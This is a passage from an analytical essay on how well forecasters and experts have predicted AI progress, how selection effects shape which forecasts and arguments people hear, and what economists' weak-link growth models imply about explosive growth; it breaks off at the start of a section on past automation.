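| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic and other AI researchers were considerably less so, though the groups are small. Every group except "others" still favored dates one to two decades away.

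If people always predict that AI is about twenty years away, they can't be basing their dates much on the state of the field. That is a reason to give the dates little weight, but some could still turn out to be right. Someone who followed this habit in 2012 would have named a year between 2028 and 2037, a range that many forecasters now consider plausible or even late.

The record of failed dates is also biased toward predictions that were too early, because those fail as soon as their date passes. A prediction can't be shown to be too late until the event happens, so in 2012 none of the 95 predictions could have failed that way. To find predictions that were too cautious, we need forecasts about nearer and smaller events.

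### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments (mostly on geopolitics and economics), and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general.

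The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally again after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast well.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned more if they correctly predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Superforecasters did better at this, but according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, they did so by predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts together, so a high score may reflect familiarity with their peers more than insight into the future.

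Outcomes are known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these 38 questions concern AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) or the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

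| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. Both made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but some forecasters also had specific reasons for caution. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the arguments that the teams recorded. Those who expected AI to take longer thought that it might need new breakthroughs or run short of training data. They also pointed to the field's poor forecasting record, including Kurzweil's errors, so the failures of earlier optimists helped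 to make the 2022 forecasts too low.

It seems reasonable for these results to shift our trust from superforecasters towards AI experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3, because the experts gave a typical outcome about three times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 2 in 1,000 for the experts and 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65. That ratio is too high because it treats the four outcomes as independent, when they share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, and so come close to being a single finding.

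The experts may also have been right about AI because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, whatever the field. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

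Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

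### The odds of explosive growth

The participants also estimated the probability that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30%. At the end of the tournament, the median estimate was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts.

In a survey over the following months, superforecasters gave 3% and experts 10%. The experts seem to have moved most of the way towards the superforecasters, but the comparison is unreliable. Fifty-eight experts answered the question in the survey, but only 10 of the experts who took the survey had answered it in the tournament, where their median was 16.9%. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, unlike the tournament.

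Debate seems to have changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The spread of superforecasters' dates for the arrival of advanced AI narrowed by 38%, while the spread among AI experts widened by 35%, although only nine experts answered. A later study, in which a smaller group of opponents debated for two months, had much the same result.

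Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no one will check their forecasts soon. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some of the survey's answers contradict each other. Superforecasters' median probability of a year with 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although any such year before 2070 would also count toward the later deadline. Experts' medians were 16% and 10%. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have given a lower probability for the later date. The participants probably had no settled view, and small differences in wording changed their answers. A figure such as 2.75% therefore shows little more than that superforecasters thought explosive growth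 very unlikely.

Trusting whoever did best on the 38 resolved questions doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and people's estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had adjusted their expectations to its speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually not much. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

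| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
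| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but they were a little easier than the table makes them look. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and some respondents took this into account. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecasts missed partly because respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

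Forecasts of what happened outside the tests were less accurate. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, and the outdated starting figure they saw explains only part of the error. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19 billion at most, but it grew nearly fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did.

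### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has published two detailed stories about the future of AI, and enough time has passed to compare both with events. The first, "What 2026 Looks Like", appeared in 2021 and described each year from 2022 onwards. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with predicting the boom in chatbots and the rise of models that reason step by step. Both developments were far from obvious in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

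The essay was a narrative that gave no probabilities for most of its claims, so nobody can score it as strictly as the tournament. Readers also notice a story's correct predictions more easily than its claims that were vague or would have come true anyway. Kokotajlo's predictions about social effects were less accurate. He expected AI-made propaganda to become a major political force, but Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, quotes someone who worked on his second scenario conceding that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

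That second scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed the first nine months of its own scenario. It compared each measurable quantity with the scenario's path and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

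That figure depends on the method of averaging. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports 58–66% when averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when counting every prediction separately. The group considers the lower range more informative.

The forecast of how much AI speeds up programmers received a mark of only 17%, which lowered the average for a debatable reason. In its comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project explains that a study published after the scenario showed programmers gaining less from AI in early 2025 than the group had assumed. The low mark mostly reflects the correction to that starting estimate. Revenue, by contrast, was higher than the scenario predicted.

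A slower pace would delay the scenario's events without changing what happens. The scenario places the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those intervals stretch to about 32 and 51 months, which puts the jump between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates even later unless AI itself sped up the research.

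This calculation assumes that the later events are delayed but just as likely as before. The grading can't test that assumption, because none of the predictions for 2025 involved AI systems improving themselves without people. Even if all of them had come true on time, that kind of self-improvement could still stall later.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind the scenario before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than the scenario predicted, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions now looked "scarily close". The scenario's forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. These shifts within little more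 than a year suggest that anyone using the dates should allow a wide margin of error in both directions.

AI enthusiasts can also overestimate revenue. According to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) sketched an annual rate of about $100 billion by 2026, but reports that spring put OpenAI at around $25 billion and Anthropic at $19–20 billion. Even the most generous estimate was about $60 billion. The scorecard leaves open the essay's main forecast, that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

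### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked them about time horizons, meaning the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The question used an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half.

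The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected a result of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts. The question closes at the end of 2026, but the forecasts look too low again.

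The panel's longer-range views moved in the same direction. The institute asked the panel to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.9 to 8.1 among experts and from 7.5 to 7.9 among superforecasters.

Superforecasters used to expect advanced AI later than AI experts did, but that gap has closed or reversed. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, against 2046 for the experts. In 2026 superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups were also asked when most of the panel would agree that AI can outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work, assuming it happens this century. Superforecasters said 2047 and experts said 2050. The two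 studies used different definitions and surveyed different people, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

### From test scores to an explosion

Sceptics' underestimates of AI's test scores may be poor evidence that they are also underestimating its effect on the economy. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The scores for 2025 were therefore almost as probable on one view as on the other (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

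People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about what follows. Epoch AI uses the example of Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who differ mainly over how much high scores mean. RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, and few of them run in parallel. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and experiments whose value may be unclear for months. A model can therefore beat human experts on RE-Bench without being able to take over real AI research.

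The evidence about AI's economic effects is mixed and hard to extrapolate. AI revenue grew faster than most enthusiasts in the survey expected, which suggests that people find the systems useful. But $30 billion in revenue is about 0.03% of world output, and explosive growth of 30% would add a thousand times as much in a single year. So revenue can exceed every forecast for several years before anyone knows whether growth will reach 30%, or even Kurzweil's 3.5%.

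The errors also ran in different directions, so multiplying every forecast by the same factor wouldn't correct them. The tournament's participants underestimated benchmark scores, the 2025 respondents got most of them about right, and the *AI 2027* forecasters expected too much. Revenue was higher than the survey's forecast and lower than Aschenbrenner's.

The surprise about benchmarks should still affect a forecast of explosive growth, because it affects the chance that AI research will be automated. Suppose that someone in 2022 gave automation a 20% chance, and gave rapid growth a 14% chance if automation happened and no chance otherwise. Their overall chance of rapid growth was then 2.8%, close to the superforecasters' answer. If the test results were three times as probable in a world heading for automation as in one that was not, the chance of automation rises to 43% and the chance of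 rapid growth to 6%. The forecast roughly doubles, but the 14% stays the same. The forecaster would need evidence about how an economy responds when research becomes cheap to change it.

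## How selection shapes the forecasts and arguments people hear

A track record includes only published forecasts, which are not a random sample of what informed people believe. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, to spend years on the case for an explosion and to find an audience for their predicted dates. This produces selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people, arguments or data that reach us were selected in a way related to the conclusion. Selection also affects which sceptics people hear. These effects change how much anyone should learn from hearing that experts expect an explosion, but they don't show whether one will happen.

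### Who becomes an AI expert

Imagine that human-level AI is 50 years away and that students' guesses are spread evenly from 20 to 80 years, so they are right on average. If only those who guess less than 40 years think the field is worth joining, the average guess inside the field is 30 years, even though nobody there reasoned worse than anyone else.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this sorting happens twice, once when people choose AI as a field and again when some of them choose to work on general AI. Published predictions fit this account. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the following medians for predictions made since 2000, from an updated version of the collection Armstrong and Sotala used.

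| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on general AI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Others | 2101 |

Sorting does harm only when some groups are heard more than others, and in practice the optimistic groups speak more. Of 41 statements since 2000, general AI researchers made 13, and people outside both AI and futurism made only six, so the date of 2101 is based on very little evidence. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI researchers of one kind or the other.

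The gap between the groups may also arise because AGI researchers know more, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* tries to distinguish these causes from selection by the pattern each would leave in the forecasts. Underestimating their own projects should shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion, selection should make the group look like the optimistic end of the wider field, and knowledge should narrow the range of dates. On a graph the three patterns look much the same, and all of them roughly fit the data.

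The gap is therefore more an upper limit on the bias than an estimate of it. The gap between general AI researchers and other AI researchers puts that limit at about two decades.

Adding two decades to a forecast of 2027 would be a mistake. The older predictions mostly looked decades ahead with little evidence, so the forecaster's temperament could strongly influence them. AI Impacts limits the argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, and a forecaster who extends a measured trend by a year or two relies less on judgement.

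### Who answers surveys

A survey that invites everyone in the field doesn't favour enthusiasts in its invitations, but people can still decline to answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups of researchers for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and a conference speaker replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many sceptics declined for that reason, the results would lean towards early dates.

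Müller and Bostrom checked whether non-respondents to their survey were more sceptical by picking 28 of them and urging them by personal email to respond. The three who did all expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group, so there was no sign of this. But the other 25 still did not respond, and the most irritated sceptics were probably among them.

The largest survey offers better evidence. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023, 15% of those with working addresses responded, or 2,778 people. That is low, but not unusual for a large list of specialists. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey of AI researchers, had a response rate of 6.2%.

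Grace and colleagues took several steps against bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had little to react to (although it did link to earlier surveys). A pilot showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate substantially, so everyone got the offer. The team then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not:

- Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
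- Women were 66% as common.
- People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate.
- People in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate.

Most of these differences had no detectable link to the dates people gave, but region did. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than the rest did, so the shortage of answers from Asia would, if anything, have made the overall date slightly too late. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, so committed believers are unlikely to have dominated the sample.

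These checks can't detect a difference of opinion between two people with the same job, gender and region. The survey asked how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was "even chance". For a rough estimate of how much response bias could matter, suppose half the respondents gave that answer or a higher one. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share of the field would be a third. A factor of two seems large for an invitation that didn't mention an explosion, and a third would still be considerable support.

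The broad sample was also more cautious than the best-known forecasters. Its median estimates were a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession by then.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who object to the survey organisers' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people prioritise the risk of human extinction from AI. Grace answered by pointing to her own essay on the counterarguments. Organisers' views could influence which questions a survey asks, but it is harder to see how they would change 2,778 people's answers to a given question.

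### How the wording changes the answer

A forecast can double depending on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take before machines had a 50% chance of beating people at every task. They asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and used the answers to work out when the chance would reach 50%. The first wording gave 17 years and the second gave 34.

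In a second comparison, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart.

Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

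Survey wording creates a selection effect when people choose which answer to repeat. A believer can truthfully report that AI researchers see a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at everything by 2027, while a sceptic can truthfully report that respondents to the same survey expect full automation in the next century. People can also choose which years to compare. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, but of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey had also covered, 15 had moved later since 2016.

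### One-sided searches for arguments

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) describes how selection affects arguments rather than people. A small, intelligent community has spent years looking for reasons to expect dangerously powerful AI, and no community has put the same effort into looking for reasons against. Sempere, a forecaster, was writing about extinction risk, but the point applies equally to an intelligence explosion.

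One of Sempere's forecasting colleagues compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a newcomer who weighs the published arguments will find the defenders better prepared, whether or not God exists. Similarly, people who hear the case for AI risk and think it is nonsense usually go and do something else, and the debate loses the objections of the neuroscientists and engineers among them. If asked, they might give reasons that sound weak, but they have not had years to improve them.

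In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that scepticism about existential risk from AI gets plenty of media coverage, but that scholars have done little to develop it.

In an essay quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell describes how the filter works over several rounds. People who find the first argument unconvincing stop listening. The rest raise objections and hear a second round of arguments, after which some of them leave too. Suppose 1,000 people start, and each of five rounds persuades 70% of those who hear it.

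| Round | People who hear it | People it persuades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 |

Believers can now correctly say that 70% of those who have heard the whole case accept it, and that every dropout rejected a step most listeners found convincing. But if people's doubts at each round are independent, only 17% of a random group would accept all five steps. Sempere noticed the same pattern in conversation. Advocates report that each newcomer has a different objection and that they can answer each one individually, so nobody ever has to answer all the objections together.

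One reader of Trammell's argument pointed out that if believers had found five arguments persuasive merely by chance, one more sound objection should change many of their minds. Committed believers are usually hard to persuade, so something besides chance must be holding the group together. Another reader spent four years going through the critics' replies, including Hanson's, and became more worried because the critics seemed to miss the main points. This is some evidence for the believers, but it would be stronger if the critics had put in comparable effort, since hasty criticism tends to be poor whether or not its target is right.

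Sempere also suspects social pressure, because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI industry is based, tend to become more worried about AI. But they also meet more people who build it, which could explain the change too. After all these discounts, Sempere still gave a 40% chance that advanced AI able to seek power would be feasible by 2070 and about a 10% chance of catastrophe.

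### Which forecasts and trends get attention

Striking forecasts seem to get more attention than dull ones, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys, the paper on the 2016 survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, in any field. Headline writers tend to pick the early end of a range. For example, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports experts' changed views under a headline saying superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Readers who remember only "next year" miss what the forecasters said about later dates.

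Trends go through a similar filter, because people extrapolate the ones that have been rising. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the repeated doubling of coal output. As Fisher and Severini recount, Adams extended the law to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Anyone looking for signs of acceleration in 1904 would have chosen coal over a quantity that had stopped growing. Some steep trends have temporary causes, so trends chosen for their steepness will, on average, flatten afterwards.

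People can make the same mistake with AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Researchers then turn to harder tests on which scores are still low, so a chart of currently popular benchmarks will nearly always show a steep climb. The improvement is real, but part of the steepness comes from the choice of tests. A sceptic can likewise understate progress by picking a test on which scores have barely moved.

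### Who holds the data

The companies that sell AI hold the best data on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how far AI has automated this research, and that the leading companies are best placed to track it. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to share such figures for competitive, regulatory and reputational reasons. Outsiders who have to infer the figures from indirect signs will get much less accurate estimates. Even when a company gives an outside evaluator access, as Anthropic did with METR, the public may see only a redacted report.

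It isn't obvious whether companies' interests lead them to exaggerate AI progress or play it down. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". Impressive figures attract investors and staff. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect them from new competitors. But a company that found its research accelerating alarmingly would also have reasons to keep quiet, since the news might prompt regulation or help a rival.

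Readers can still ask what else the company could have published. If it tracks twenty internal measures of how much AI helps its researchers and releases only the one that rose most, the figure may be accurate and still give readers little information about the other nineteen. A measure that the company had committed in advance to publishing, whatever the result, would be much stronger evidence.

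### What a convincing case is worth

A likelihood ratio can be used to work out how much to discount a case found through a one-sided search. Suppose that advocates would find a convincing case for an intelligence explosion 95% of the time if one is coming, and 60% of the time if it is not. The ratio is 95 divided by 60, or about 1.6, so someone who gave the claim a 10% chance before hearing the case should now give it 15%. A listener who forgot about the search, and assumed that a false claim would produce such a good case only 10% of the time, would use a ratio of 9.5 and arrive at 51%.

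Repeated attempts can make it likely that someone will build a convincing case for a false claim. Suppose a single attempt to build a convincing case succeeds 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Success in one attempt, chosen in advance, would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. After nine independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96% if the claim is true and 61% if it is false, so the ratio falls to 1.6 for someone who hears only that an attempt succeeded. Someone who saw all nine attempts and counted three successes would have a ratio of about 6.

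This discount applies to the mere existence of a convincing case. A reader who checks the steps can learn more. Some evidence, such as a repeatable measurement, is hard to produce for a false claim however long people search. Arguments built from loosely defined concepts are much easier to produce, and Sempere distrusts those most.

### The same test for sceptics

The students in the earlier example who stayed out of AI guessed 60 years on average, ten years too many. This sorting biases both groups, and AI Impacts expects people outside the field to be somewhat too pessimistic. Their error is smaller than that of the people in AI because there are more of them.

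Economists train on data from a century and a half of stable growth, with models that assume stable growth. For most of that period, an economist who predicted growth of 30% a year would have had to defend the forecast to colleagues. This training and pressure from colleagues could make the profession slow to recognise a real change, even if each economist reasons carefully from the data.

Commentators also have an incentive to debunk famous predictions, because doing so reliably attracts readers and a columnist can do it in an afternoon. Many of the sceptical arguments people hear are therefore ones that work well in 800 words. This filter differs from the one that shapes believers' arguments, but it isn't obviously better.

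Sceptics who become convinced also stop counting as sceptics, so the remaining sceptics are always people whom the arguments have not yet persuaded. It is therefore unsurprising that they have heard the case and are unmoved, and this is hardly any evidence against the arguments.

The same calculation applies to rebuttals. If critics would find a convincing rebuttal 95% of the time when no explosion is coming and 70% of the time when one is, hearing one should lower a 10% estimate to just under 8%. Someone who hears both a convincing case for an explosion and a convincing rebuttal ends up at 11%, close to the original 10%.

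### Selection that tracks knowledge

People may also hold a view because they know more about the subject. Doctors trust vaccines more than other people do, presumably because they know more about medicine. AI experts could likewise expect faster progress because they understand the technology better. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, since AI experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks were more accurate than superforecasters'.

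Other evidence points to a weaker link. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI soon did no better than the rest. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates researchers predicted. If technical knowledge were the main reason for expecting AI early, the most experienced researchers should predict earlier dates. But the groups in that comparison had only about 35 to 65 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

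A more basic reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't refute it. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton attributed his concern about AI partly to being "mildly depressed". That may well explain why he worries more than his colleagues do, but it doesn't make AI any safer. Sempere's colleague, who made the comparison with apologetics, also recalled the archives of rebuttals that defenders of evolution compiled against creationists. Those defenders were right, though they too felt they had an answer to everything.

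The reply is correct. Selection effects can cancel evidence such as "most people who have studied this agree" and return a listener to roughly the estimate they had before, but they can't push it lower. A sceptic who concludes that the believers are wrong because they are a selected group has made a separate mistake.

### Ways to reduce the problem

Registering forecasts in advance prevents people from selecting only the successes afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited anyone to submit predictions for the year, as its organisers had done for 2025. Everyone answers the same questions, and the misses stay on record with the hits. But these questions have to resolve soon, so they mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, on which believers and sceptics often agree.

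Conditional questions address the dispute more directly. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. People who say in advance what a result would mean can't easily reinterpret it later. Eighteen people are too few to represent either camp, but the method would work with more.

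Paying outsiders to study the question addresses the problem that doubters leave. The $50 reward in Grace's survey bought about a quarter of an hour from people who might otherwise have ignored it. Building the best sceptical case would take years of salary, and few funders have an obvious reason to pay for it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that several universities, governments and civil society groups test the influential models. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND study's own text, under the direction of human researchers, which shows how difficult full independence has become.)

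A broad panel of forecasters is less selected than the group behind any one scenario, but it can also be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted the score AI would reach on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

People who change sides are informative because they have moved against whatever selected them for their original view. A sceptic with a reputation to protect seldom admits error without a reason, so a public reversal is stronger evidence than another statement from a lifelong believer. But publicity is selective about reversals, as it is about forecasts. A sceptic who now expects superintelligence next year makes a good news story, while someone who has quietly become less worried may get no coverage.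 Several reversals in the same month may also be responses to the same news. The fairest way to count reversals is to ask the same people the same question repeatedly and record every change in either direction, as the Forecasting Research Institute can do with its standing panel.

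## What economists' growth models predict

Standard growth models can produce explosive growth, and most economists who think such growth is unlikely accept this. They doubt that machines will soon be able to do every task that production needs. In these models, output stays limited as long as some essential work depends on people, however good machines become at everything else.

### Weak links

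In 1993 Kremer, who also built the population model, based a theory of production on weak links (essential tasks). According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), the loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired the theory. Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have prevented the explosion.

Suppose that output Y depends on two tasks, done in the amounts X₁ and X₂. Economists often combine them like this:

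Yᵐ = a₁X₁ᵐ + a₂X₂ᵐ, where m = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constants a₁ and a₂ set the importance of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task replaces the other. If σ is 0.5, then m is −1 and the equation becomes

1/Y = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂.

The stages of a journey add up in the same way. A faster plane can cut the flying time almost to zero, but the drive to the airport takes just as long.

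Now choose units so that output starts at 1. If markets are competitive, each term on the right equals the share of spending that goes to that task, so the two terms are s and 1 − s. If machines make the first task free and unlimited, its term falls to zero and leaves 1/Y = 1 − s. Output has therefore risen to

Y = 1/(1 − s).

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so free and unlimited software would make the economy about 2% larger. If tasks worth 50% of output became free and unlimited, output would double, and if tasks worth 90% did, it would grow tenfold. These figures assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. For other values below 1, the factor by which output grows is raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

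| Share of output made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 | 1,000 |

The gain is small at every value of σ in the table when machines do a small share of the work, but it depends almost entirely on σ when they do most of it. At σ = 1 or above, no task is essential, and output becomes infinite if even one task is unlimited.

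These gains raise the level of output once, so they affect growth only while they are arriving. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a little under a fifth, which adds less than two percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years. At σ = 0.75, output more than triples, or grows about 13% a year over the same period.

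The formula also assumes that the amount of every other task stays the same, but displaced office workers would presumably look for other work. Suppose that the economy consists of cognitive labour, physical labour and capital in equal thirds, with σ = 0.5. If AI takes over the cognitive third and those workers leave the workforce, output rises by half. If they all move into physical work and double its supply, 1/Y becomes 1/6 + 1/3, and output doubles. Retraining them would take time, so the gain in the first few years would probably be nearer the lower figure.

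### How easily tasks have replaced one another

Economists can't observe σ between tasks directly, but they have estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. That should be easier than replacing one task with another, because firms can respond by automating more tasks, so these estimates are an upper limit on σ. Jones and Tonetti, who use 0.3, cite a review of many studies with a preferred estimate of 0.3 and newer papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7.

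Spending on computers provides separate evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it as it got cheaper. These figures seem to me the growth literature's best single piece of evidence for weak links.

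### Measuring past automation

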